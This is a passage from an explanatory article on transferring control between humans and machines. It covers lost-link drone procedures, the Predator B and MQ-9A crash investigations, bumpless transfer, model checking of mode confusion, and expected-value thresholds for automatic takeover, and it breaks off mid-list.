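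Exaggerated movement adds little when the robot has already announced who the radio is for, because everyone knows the goal and the straight path is both faster and closer to what they expect. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) discusses work that treats a robot's choice of actions as implicit communication, and notes that this matters when the robot and the observer have no explicit way to communicate. When words are available, they are usually the better signal for a handover, and movement can confirm them.

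Legibility also covers only part of what a person needs to know when a robot hands them an object, because the formula measures only guesses about a destination. An arm that stops in front of someone might be offering the radio, asking for one or reaching past them to a shelf. Gaze, pose and timing can narrow this down. Turning the robot's head towards a person suggests who the object is for, holding the object out handle first suggests an offer, and a pause gives the person time to take it. Each cue is still ambiguous on its own, since a robot may also turn its cameras towards someone to avoid hitting them. The robot should therefore keep its grip until it detects a steady pull, which is better evidence that the person has the object than a glance or an outstretched hand. A pilot likewise keeps flying until the other pilot accepts control.

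### Whether more channels help

There is good evidence that adding a sound, a light or a vibration helps in some cases where people miss a message on a screen. Rosenkrans recounts a 2007 report from the captain of a DC-9 whose first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked it out of the mode that held the aircraft's altitude. In light turbulence, neither pilot noticed the slow climb that followed until an altitude alert warned them after 250 feet. The FAA also suggests a sound when the autopilot has been holding the controls against a persistent force, such as the drag of ice on one wing, so that the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects by itself.

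A second channel is also useful when the first is busy. EASA advises giving visual feedback to users who already have a lot to listen to, and audio feedback to users whose eyes are occupied. It also sees a benefit in combining channels, because one can confirm or back up another. Designers of takeover requests in cars make similar choices.

However, an extra signal can also interfere with the operator's other work. In a dissertation on automated alarms, Colcombe found that sounds tended to pull people's attention quickly to the alarm at the expense of their other task. More false alerts made performance on that task worse, and grading the alerts by likelihood did not solve the problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) also describes a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people comply less with an alert as its false alarms increase. If the tablet beeps 40 times an hour for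 warm rocks and once for a hand-back, an operator who ignores every beep will be right about the 40 rocks but will miss the hand-back.

Signals can also conflict with one another. NASA describes how the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 received two contradictory indications about the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. While the pilots tried to make sense of these and finish a checklist, their airspeed fell too low. By the time a device shook the control column to warn them, they were about to lose control. Even a loud, clear message can fail to register. In several other accidents, a disoriented pilot kept pushing the nose down while a recorded voice repeated "terrain, terrain", in some cases for ten seconds or more.

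On balance, an extra channel is worth adding for messages that need an answer but is a poor idea for routine updates. The drone could show its progress silently on the map and use one distinctive tone only when it offers to hand the search back to the operator. If the operator does not respond, a different channel, such as a vibration or a radio call, is more likely to work than a louder tone, because the operator may already be listening to something else. Even then, the drone's software cannot determine whether the operator missed the message or the radio link lost it.

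## Why acknowledgements cannot give certainty over an unreliable link

If an operator's tablet acknowledges every message it receives from a drone, the drone's software can resend any message that gets no reply. But the acknowledgement travels over the same radio link, so the tablet cannot tell whether it arrived. The drone could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then the drone could not tell whether its own reply arrived. Computer scientists have proved that no number of further replies can remove this uncertainty.

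### Knowing and common knowledge

Two parties can both know a fact without it being common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Joint intention theory requires mutual belief, which is similar except that beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write E for "everyone knows" and C for common knowledge. For a fact φ:

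Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ, and so on

In this sense, a computer knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which its records would be the same as they are now.

An old puzzle shows why the extra levels matter. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice has worked out that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. Neither child learned anything new about the mud from the announcement, but Alice learned that Bob knew at least one of them was muddy. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

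Two pilots in one cockpit are in much the same position as the children, because each hears the words and sees that the other has heard them. An operator and a drone on the far side of a valley can only exchange messages.

### The generals who could not attack

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described what is now called the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army camp on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

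General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A does not know this, so A will not yet attack. B realizes this and sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. He gets through again, but B does not know that he did. Each further acknowledgement confirms that the previous message arrived, but its sender cannot know that it arrived without yet another acknowledgement.

Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no plan can work:

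1. Suppose the generals have a plan that guarantees a joint attack once a certain number of messages have arrived.
2. The general who sends the last of these messages cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way.
3. Under the plan, neither general ever attacks alone. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message never arrives.
4. The last message was unnecessary, and the plan works with one message fewer.
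5. The same reasoning removes the next message, and the one before it, until none are left. But with no messages, B has never heard of the attack, so the plan cannot work.

The proof holds even if the messenger gets through every time, because the generals have to allow for the possibility that he won't. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the general result that a message's arrival can never become common knowledge when delivery is uncertain.

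*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a long run of successful messages can be very different from the certainty the generals insist on. Two players each choose A or B. In the usual situation, both do best by choosing A. In a rarer one, both do best by choosing B, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than each would have gained if both had chosen B. Only the first player learns which situation they are in. If it is the rarer one, her computer automatically sends a message, the second player's computer does the same in reply, and the replies continue until the link loses one.

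The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof* gives the usual situation a probability of 0.51 and the rarer one 0.49. If the link also loses one message in ten, the players might reason as follows:

- The second player has received nothing. Either this is the usual situation (0.51), or it is the rarer one and the link lost the message (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The usual situation is far more likely, so he chooses A.
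- The first player has sent a message and had no reply. Either the link lost her message (0.1), or it lost the reply (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). There is a 53 percent chance that her message never arrived, in which case the second player will choose A. She therefore chooses A too.
- The same odds apply to whoever is waiting for the next reply, so both choose A however many messages have arrived.

This is hard to believe as a prediction about people, since two friends who had exchanged 20 messages would surely both choose B. The argument holds only if each player follows every step and expects the other to do the same. It is more useful as a warning to designers that many acknowledgements do not by themselves make it safe to act when acting alone is worse than not acting.

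### What an extra message changes

The search drone offers control to the operator over a link that loses each message with probability 0.1. We can compare two rules, assuming neither side resends any messages.

Under the first rule, the operator takes control when the offer arrives, and the drone gives up control only when it receives the acceptance. If the offer arrives but the acceptance does not, both hold control. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

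To prevent this, a designer might add a third message. The operator now waits for the drone's confirmation before taking control, and the drone gives up control when it sends that confirmation. They can no longer both have control at the same time. But if the first two messages arrive and the third does not, neither has control. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

A fourth message, for which the drone waits before letting go, brings back the first error.

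| Messages | Transfer completed | Drone still in control | Both in control | Nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.810 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Three | 0.729 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Four | 0.656 | 0.271 | 0.073 | 0 |

Each added message slightly lowers the probability of a harmful error, but only because more exchanges break off early and leave the drone in control. An exchange that reaches its last message always has a one in ten chance of going wrong there.

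The FAA's cockpit exchange also has three steps, but the student starts flying at the second, so losing the third cannot leave the aircraft without a pilot.

### When resending is enough

Radios do resend messages, which reduces this risk. Suppose each side sends every message three times, and each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of being lost. The chance of losing all three copies is then 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Under the two-message rule, this cuts the chance that both sides hold control from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent. With six copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a million.

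Most messages between a drone and its operator do not require both to act at the same instant, so certainty about delivery is not essential. When the drone finds a missing hiker, for example, the operator needs to know soon, so the drone can send the report more than once, provided that a number or timestamp marks each repeat. Later messages also act as acknowledgements. If the drone offers control to the operator and then receives steering commands from the tablet, the operator must have seen the offer, even if the link lost the acceptance message.

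Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge, which are enough for parties who must all act eventually, or within a fixed period of each other. They find that these forms are attainable in many practical cases. The theorem is therefore no reason to distrust an ordinary radio exchange between parties who can wait.

Resending fails when the same obstruction blocks every copy. If the drone is behind a ridge for two minutes and sends six copies over three seconds in that time, the ridge blocks all six. If this happens during one transfer in a hundred, the failure rate is about one in a hundred rather than one in a million.

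It also fails when there is no time to wait. A drone flying at 10 metres a second towards a cliff covers 30 metres during those three seconds. A copy that arrives late can do more harm than one that never arrives. Suppose the drone offers control at 15:42:00, stops waiting for a reply after 25 seconds and turns for home. The operator's delayed acceptance arrives at 15:42:40. If the software still acts on it, the drone stops and waits for commands from an operator who has seen it turn for home and gone back to the radio.

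### Choosing which error to risk

Since the designer cannot remove all doubt, they have to choose which error to allow. For searching the woods, overlap is better than a gap. If the drone and the walkers both search strip 12, they waste some time, but if neither does, the hiker may die. For steering, a short gap may be better, because two sources of commands can put an aircraft out of control, as at Moscow, while a drone can hover for a few minutes with nobody steering it. An aeroplane cannot hover, so its designer might choose differently.

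Before take-off, the parties should also agree on a default holder, who has the task whenever a transfer is in doubt. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, messages cannot create common knowledge when their delivery is uncertain. But the operators can agree on the rule face to face at the trailhead, and an engineer can put the same rule in the drone's software. Silence then has an agreed meaning without anyone having to send a message.

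A time limit restricts how long the doubt can last. The drone might grant control only until 15:43:00, with the tablet requesting extensions while the operator is steering. If no extension arrives, the tablet stops sending commands at 15:43:00, and the drone takes control back two seconds later. This gap allows for small differences between the clocks, so the operator and the drone never steer at once. A lost message can still leave nobody steering for a while, but control always returns to the drone.

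### Lost-link procedures

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, uses a time limit and a default for remotely piloted aircraft. Its *Annex 10* (2021) defines three states for the control link between the pilot's station and the aircraft.

| State | Condition | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The pilot can manage the flight safely and in good time | An interruption begins |
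| Decision | The interruption has not yet outlasted the "lost C2 Link decision time" | The link recovers, or the time runs out |
| Lost | The interruption has outlasted that time | The pilot takes a deliberate action to restore normal control |

ICAO counts excessive delay as an interruption, so it treats a link that delivers every message too late like one that delivers none. The system can declare the link lost on its own, but a returning signal is not enough to restore normal control. This stricter rule for recovery is sensible because a working radio does not prove that anyone is at the controls.

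The decision time has to suit the airspace, so no single figure applies. Diotalevi (2026), writing on behalf of air traffic controllers in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, reports that ICAO's panel is still working out performance values for the link. He warns that delays on the link may force controllers to keep aircraft further apart, especially around airports.

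The aircraft also needs something to do once the link is lost. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) introduced procedures for controllers. UAS Vision's *FAA Ads UAS to Lost Link Procedures* explains that the uplink carries commands to the aircraft, the downlink carries its status back, and losing either counts as a lost link. If only the downlink fails, the aircraft may still be obeying the pilot, but the pilot cannot see that it is, just as a general whose messenger has not returned cannot know whether the message arrived.

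A later version of the controllers' instructions, *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, lists what a lost-link procedure should contain at a minimum:

- the route the aircraft will follow;
- the points where it will circle, and its altitudes;
- how people will communicate;
- places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible.

The procedure differs between aircraft and operations, so controllers must have the right one to hand. According to CFI Notebook, a website for flight instructors, when code 7400 appears on a controller's display, the controller should look up the procedure and clear the way for the aircraft to follow it. The controller can then predict what the aircraft will do without exchanging messages with it.

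Smaller drones follow the same principle. The FAA proposed that the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone, automatically carry out a predetermined action if it loses communication, and that its flight manual name the action. The drone must also be unable to take off when the link is inadequate (Federal Register, 2022). One pilot might supervise up to 20 of these drones, and could not improvise a plan for each if a shared link failed. The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to cover other failures too, such as losing the link and navigation together. The FAA replied that its criteria already dealt with these concerns.

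A fallback can still be wrong for the conditions. NASA's *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* calls for procedures that get the aircraft down safely even if the weather changes unexpectedly. Diotalevi notes that collision-avoidance equipment stays active after the link is lost, so an aircraft may leave its planned route to avoid a military jet sent to intercept it. For the search drone, climbing clear of the trees and flying back to the trailhead is a good default unless a rescue helicopter is in the valley.

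### Transfers between ground stations

ICAO uses "handover" to mean passing control of an aircraft from one pilot's station to another. The operator's manual must contain the handover procedure and the phrases to use, and the procedure must include a report on how well the link has been working. A handover may begin only if the receiving station can confirm that its own link to the aircraft is good enough. This check makes a failure less likely, but a link that worked a second ago may still lose the next message.

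With two stations, the aircraft itself can decide which one controls it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5, another delivery drone, as reproduced by Justia (2022), make transfer between stations optional. A manufacturer who wants approval for this feature must demonstrate a "positive transfer" by test, with only one station able to control the drone at a time. ICAO requires the aircraft to be able to establish unambiguously, at any time, that an authorized station controls it. The FAA's wording is stricter, because two stations could both be authorized.

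If the aircraft keeps the only valid record of which station controls it, two pilots cannot both steer it, but they can still be mistaken about what the record says. If the aircraft switches to the second station and the message announcing the switch is lost, the first pilot has stopped steering, the second is still waiting, and nobody is flying the aircraft. The lost-link timer may not help, because the second station's radio can keep exchanging routine signals with the aircraft while its pilot does nothing. The aircraft therefore needs a time limit for the second pilot's first command as well as one for loss of the link. The limit on the first command would also cover a pilot who receives the message and does not respond.

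ICAO's link standards apply from November 26, 2026, and the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a consultation draft, copies them into national rules with the same date. However, Diotalevi reports a recommendation to postpone the companion standards, which cover international operation of these aircraft, until November 2030. ICAO's handover checks cover the quality of the link but not the position of the levers at the receiving station, which played a part in the 2006 crash of a Predator B drone.

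## Receiving a task in the condition it was left

A transfer can fail even when it is clear who holds the task, if the receiver is mistaken about the condition of the task or the machine. Such mistakes contributed to the loss of two large drones, one in Arizona in 2006 and one in Nevada in 2016. In both cases the receiving console sent the aircraft a setting that its crew had not checked.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

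On the night of April 25, 2006, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was using a Predator B to watch the Mexican border. The pilot, an employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat in a ground control station in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever" that did one thing when the console was used to fly the aircraft and another when it was used to work the camera.

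| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If the first console failed, the pilot could move to the second, whose lever would then control the fuel.

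The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence:

1. The pilot took over from a colleague at 3:00 a.m., after a normal briefing. Soon afterwards a screen on the first console went blank and came back with frozen data.
2. He told the agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the station.
3. He checked that the second console's ignition setting was "hot" and that the stability system was on. These were the first two items on the checklist for the switch. The other three told him to match the levers on the two consoles, but he was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and left the levers as they were.
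4. At 3:32:57 control passed to the second console. A second later the data log shows the condition lever in its "stop" position, and at 3:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared.
5. The pilot saw that the aircraft was not holding its altitude but did not know why. According to a technician in the station, he thought the second console had frozen too. They shut down the ground terminal so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link procedure.
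6. The procedure called for a climb, which was impossible without an engine. The aircraft glided below the reach of the radio and crashed at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

A second person reading the checklist might have prevented this. The checklist called for pilots at both consoles, and CBP's procedures called for the technician to act as co-pilot for the switch, but neither happened. The spoken exchange that flight instructors use would not have prevented it, because the same pilot was flying before and after the switch.

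The second console's display was also still set up for a camera operator. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), engine data normally appear on the pilot's main display and turn red when something is wrong, but the camera console did not usually show them there. Every fault produced the same warning tone, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had dropped. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. Shutting down the link made a restart much harder, because the aircraft could not reopen the fuel valve by itself.

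The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, whom CBP required to be in the station. It also cited repeated, unresolved console lock-ups, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak oversight by CBP.

The pilot did skip the checklist, but he was badly prepared for the switch. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. According to his training records, he had not completed the exercises in handover procedures, either on the ground or in the air. There had also been a warning in July 2004, when the engine of a very similar aircraft, operated by the US Coast Guard, stopped after its crew switched positions, but they restarted it. In the month of the Nogales crash, an FAA report, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams,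 2006), listed transfers between control locations as one of three flight-control problems behind such accidents.

The investigation led to 22 safety recommendations, 17 of them addressed to CBP. Several bear directly on the transfer:

- modify the system so that the engine cannot shut down inadvertently;
- give warnings that identify urgent faults and rank them by priority;
- provide a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight radio link;
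- find and correct the causes of the lock-ups;
- have a backup pilot, or someone equally able to help, readily available.

The most important proposal after the crash was to block any transfer while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions, because this does not rely on a pilot remembering three checklist items beside a frozen screen. The NTSB could not judge whether this worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details.

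A block of this kind would stop the handover and reveal a mismatch that would otherwise stay hidden. But a pilot whose console has frozen needs the other console quickly, so the warning should show which lever to move and where. The software should also compare the lever positions on the second console with the last commands the aircraft accepted, since the frozen console may no longer report its settings correctly.

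### The climb that looked like a malfunction

On June 7, 2016, a US Air Force crew launched an MQ-9A, the military version of the Predator B, and handed it to another crew for a short flight over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) reconstructs the next two and a half minutes.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:11 | The second crew takes control, with the autopilot holding 8,500 feet |
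| 22:28:19 | The crew change the heading the aircraft would take if it lost its link, and the aircraft begins to climb |
| 22:28:44 | The sensor operator notices the climb at about 8,900 feet. The pilot takes it for a malfunction and switches to a manual mode |
| 22:28:53 | The pilot works out the real cause, and reduces engine power from 30 to 6 percent to avoid gaining speed in the descent |
| 22:29:15 | The pilot notices the falling airspeed and raises power to 97 percent |
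| 22:29:47 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The heading was one of several values on a menu of presets. Changing one value sent them all to the aircraft, including a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. The autopilot was designed to hold the higher of the commanded altitude and the minimum, so it climbed. The crews had discussed the handover by telephone, but no rule required them to mention the minimum altitude. The aircraft had no fault, and the pilot was an instructor with 767 hours on the type.

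The pilot identified the preset after only a few seconds in manual mode. By then there was a second mismatch. Manual mode had switched off the autopilot's control of speed and altitude and its stall protection. The aircraft was flying nose-up with too little power, but the pilot had gone back to the handover checklist. The U.S. Air Force board attributed the crash to the pilot prioritizing the checklist and responding late and incorrectly to the stall.

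A checklist is therefore only a partial remedy, since the pilot at Nogales skipped one that would have saved the aircraft and the pilot in Nevada was concentrating on one while the aircraft stalled. A better display might have prevented the first misunderstanding. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends showing the current mode, its goals and the conditions that will trigger a change to another mode. A message such as "Climbing to 9,000 feet: preset minimum" would have shown the crew which setting was making the aircraft climb.

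According to Air Force Times' *Signal loss and confusion over presence of instructor pilot* (2017), a Predator crew lost contact with their aircraft in March 2016 and regained control without realizing it. Because they did not know they had control, they did not move the controls to positions that would keep the aircraft flying, and it descended into the ground.

### Bumpless transfer

When the MQ-9A pilot switched to manual control, the software changed the pitch command from 0 to 9.5 degrees to match the aircraft's actual nose-up angle. It did not match the engine command to the engine's actual power, so power fell from 100 percent to the roughly 30 percent that the pilot's control was commanding. Control engineers call a handover that avoids such jumps a bumpless transfer.

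The usual example is a proportional-integral controller, which calculates its output as:

u = K_p e + I

Here u is the output, such as a throttle setting, and e is the error, the gap between the target and measured values. K_p sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error. The integral term I builds up while an error persists. It supplies the steady output needed even when e is zero, such as the thrust that holds a drone at the right height.

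Suppose an operator is flying the search drone by hand with the throttle at 10, and the drone is 3 metres below its intended height. The operator switches on an altitude controller with K_p = 2. If I starts at 0, the output is:

u = 2 × 3 + 0 = 6

The throttle drops from 10 to 6 just when the drone needs to climb. To prevent this, the software calculates a starting value for I from the old output:

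I = u_old − K_p e = 10 − 2 × 3 = 4

The first output is then 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, the same as before, and the controller corrects from there. If it adds half the error to I every second and the drone is still 3 metres low after one second, I rises to 5.5 and the throttle to 11.5.

A transfer from a controller to a person is harder to smooth, because software can set a number in its memory but a lever stays where somebody left it. A designer has three main options:

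- fit a motor that moves the lever to match the current output;
- refuse the transfer until the person has matched it;
- keep the old output until the person moves the lever through the matching position.

With the third option, the Predator's fuel valve would have stayed open after the switch. But the lever would still have been in the "stop" position, which would have misled anyone who looked at it about what the engine was doing. A motor that moved the lever to match the valve would avoid that, but it would add another part that can fail.

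Small drones have the same problem. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) describe a test flight that spring in which their autonomous drone crossed a boundary, left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The supervising pilot had set the hand controller's throttle above neutral, although he was supposed to keep it in a suitable position in case he had to take over. He had also not told the drone what to do at the boundary, and he was slow to act once it strayed. Chambers and colleagues call it very shortsighted to blame the operator for accidents like this.

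Another way to avoid a jump is to pass control over gradually. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes this for cars, with the driver's share of control depending on the time elapsed and how well the driver is doing. In the simplest form of the idea, if the automation commands 10 and the driver 6, moving a quarter of the control at a time gives outputs of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. This suits steering, but it would make little sense for a fuel valve. The driver and the automation both steer during the transfer, so the driver needs to know how much control they have.

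Bumpless transfer keeps the output steady whether or not the output is right. If the MQ-9A's software had matched engine power as well as pitch, the aircraft would have kept climbing under power. The crew would have had more time, but they would still have thought the aircraft was malfunctioning.

### Comparing the pilot's picture with the machine

Smoothing a switch does not correct what the receiver expects the machine to do next. To look for wrong expectations before anyone flies, engineers can write the receiver's understanding of the machine as a second state machine, in the same form as the one for the handover exchange. They then run the two together and use a program to search exhaustively for sequences of events after which the two no longer match, a method called model checking.

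*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) takes its example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour simulated missions. One crew had to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered 5,000, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function to level the aircraft off there. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled that mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

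The capture function is armed at first, but the autopilot disarms it on entering the levelling-off mode. If the pilot then selects a different climb mode, nothing stops the climb. The only sign on the display is that the word "ALT" disappears from one window.

Rushby gave his imaginary pilot a simpler rule, that once capture is armed, the aircraft will level off at the chosen altitude unless the pilot disarms it. The pilot's picture agrees with the machine as long as this holds:

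pilot expects to level off = capture is armed OR the autopilot is levelling off

The program tried the possible events in different orders until it found one that broke the rule.

| Event | Autopilot's climb mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to level off? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Set rate of climb | No | No | Yes |
| The pilot arms capture | Set rate of climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
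| The aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects a rate of climb | Set rate of climb | No | Yes | No |

This is the captain's mistake, which the program found in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. Leveson and Palmer had already found the flaw by examining a specification by hand, and had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new disagreement. If the pilot pressed the button to hold the present altitude during the climb, the autopilot would now disarm capture, but the pilot would still expect it to work later. Rushby corrected this, and the program found another disagreement. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time close to the target altitude would expect to cancel the level-off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After a third change, the program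 checked all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. The program then found many errors. He added a light that was on whenever capture was armed, and made the modelled pilot look at it before every action. The pilot's expectation was then correct after each action. This shows that the light carries enough information, although real pilots often fail to look at such signals.

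In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Degani and Heymann ask whether the display and the manual give a person enough information to predict the machine's next mode. They combine a model of the machine with a model of what the user has been told, and search for pairs of states that should not occur together. For example, the search drone's tablet might show "returning" both when the battery is low and when the operator has called the drone back. If "resume" works only in the second case, an operator who has read the whole manual still cannot tell from the screen what the button will do. Rushby mentions that Degani and Heymann found a situation in an autopilot then in use where pilots could not predict the result of an action.

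More recent work applies related methods to robots. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which derives requirements for a robot that helps people dress, summarizes a project on handovers between a person and a robot in manufacturing. The project used model checking, simulation and physical experiments to verify two kinds of requirement. Safety requirements rule out bad events, such as the robot letting go of a part before the person has hold of it. Liveness requirements ensure that something good eventually happens, such as the handover finishing. A designer needs both, because a robot that never let go of the part would meet that safety requirement but never complete the handover.

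### How far an imaginary pilot can be trusted

People do not carry neat diagrams of an autopilot in their heads. A pilot may half remember a rule, hold conflicting beliefs, or be thinking about the weather. Rushby accepts that the method does not address whether someone can recall the right picture or has the attention to use it. Chambers and colleagues add that formal methods are only as good as their assumptions, and that models of how people will use or misuse small drones are unlikely to be complete or correct.

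The objection rules out using the method to prove a design safe, because a result of "no error found" shows only that the design agrees with one imaginary pilot. The objection is much weaker against using the method to find faults, which is what Rushby intended. The method reports each disagreement as a short list of events that an engineer can try in a simulator with real pilots. The imaginary pilot can be based on the training manual, and if a design surprises someone who follows the manual perfectly, a tired pilot with a worse memory is unlikely to do better.

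Rushby's example is only modest evidence that the method predicts real mistakes, because he chose an incident he already knew about and did not claim that his model matched the real autopilot. The disagreement that followed the first repair is stronger evidence because Leveson and Palmer had not reported it, although they had warned that their repair might have side effects. Nobody tested whether the disagreement would surprise real pilots.

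Researchers have also tried to make the imagined person more realistic. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a program learns a state machine from the behaviour of ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking. It then searches for a way of sharing control that succeeds whatever the learned model does. If none exists, the designers refine the model or change what the automation can do. The learned model does not depend on a designer's guess about each step, but it is based on a simulation that may also misrepresent how people behave.

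Chambers and colleagues instead assume that the system is flawed and try to make it fail. In their sample test, someone pushes the throttle up during an automatic take-off and then switches the drone to a manual mode in flight, creating the kind of mismatch that a bumpless transfer should handle. Simulated people run many of these tests first. Real people then repeat a selection in a simulator, and the tests that pass go on to real flights, where glare and fear of an accident can affect how people respond. This method captures behaviour that a state machine leaves out, but it covers only a sample of the possible sequences and can miss a rare one. Model checking covers every sequence in a much simpler model of the world, so the two methods are worth using together.

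Rushby suggested checking a pilot's understanding of one aircraft against the behavior of another to find out what a pilot changing types needs to learn. This fits Nogales closely. A Predator A pilot would expect switching consoles to leave the engine alone, but on the Predator B, the switch closes the fuel valve if the second console's lever is in the middle. A program would find this mismatch after a single event. The Nevada climb would be nearly as easy to find, since the crew expected to change only a heading and the console also sent a minimum altitude. But a program explores only what its model contains, and an analyst who left out the camera's iris control as irrelevant to flying would have found nothing wrong.

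## When a machine takes control or starts a task unasked

The MQ-9A in Nevada climbed because its crew had sent it a new setting, although they did not expect it to climb. A machine can also act without being told to. The search drone might leave its strip to circle a heat source, or take over steering from an operator who is about to fly it into a cable. The operator then learns of the transfer only once it has begun, with no chance to accept or refuse it first.

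How much of a surprise this is depends on who decided that the machine should act.

| | Who decides that it is time to act | What the drone does about a heat source |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The operator, at that moment | Shows it on the tablet and asks whether to leave the strip |
| Preauthorized response | The operator, in advance | Circles it, because the briefing said to circle anything above 30°C |
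| Self-initiation | The drone's software | Circles it, because the software estimates that a closer look is worth the delay |

A suggestion changes nothing until someone agrees to it. A preauthorized response can look identical to self-initiation from the ground, but the operator chose both its trigger and its action, as with a lost-link procedure. The distinction also depends on point of view. Designers decide in advance when almost any automatic system will act, so they see it as following instructions, while a crew that has never heard of the system sees it as acting on its own.

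Researchers use the term "mixed initiative" for teams in which either party can take the lead. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, reserve it for cases where each party has the authority to seize control from the other. Many systems described as mixed-initiative do not meet this definition, because only the person can take control. Jiang and Arkin also distinguish reactive machines, which act as soon as a sensor reading crosses a threshold, from deliberative ones, which weigh the costs and benefits first. Reactive machines are faster, but they cannot recognize a need that no single sensor shows.

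### A threshold for acting

The best-known rule for a deliberative machine comes from LookOut, a Microsoft program described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). LookOut read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

Leaving aside the option of asking, there are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. The designer gives each outcome a value. The program should act when acting has a higher expected value than not acting, which happens when the probability that the user wants help is above a threshold, p\*.

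Suppose the operator is flying the search drone by hand and the software detects what may be a cable ahead. These values are invented:

| | Takeover needed | Takeover not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The drone takes over | −1 | −5 |
| The drone does nothing | −100 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the takeover is needed, the expected values are:

- taking over: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (−5) = 4p − 5
- doing nothing: p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 0 = −100p

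The two are equal when 104p = 5, so p\* = 5/104, or about 0.05. The drone should take over even if there is only a 6 percent chance that the cable is real. In general:

p\* = cost of a needless action ÷ (cost of a needless action + benefit of a needed one)

Here the loss is 5 and the gain is 99, which is the difference between −1 and −100. Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1, but rescaling all the values in the same way doesn't change the threshold.

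The threshold depends on the situation. If the operator is holding the drone steady beside a climber, a sudden swerve could hurt someone. Setting the value of a needless takeover at −50 raises the threshold to 50/149, or about 0.34. Horvitz gives a milder example, in which an unwanted calendar window is worse for a user who is concentrating on something else. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* adds that such rules for today's software agents must account for whether an action can be undone. A user can close a needless calendar window with one click, but may never recover a needlessly deleted file.

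Asking the user is a third option. Suppose a question costs 1 if no takeover is needed, and that the delay makes the outcome −10 if one is. The expected value of asking is then −1 − 9p, which gives two thresholds:

- below 0.01, do nothing;
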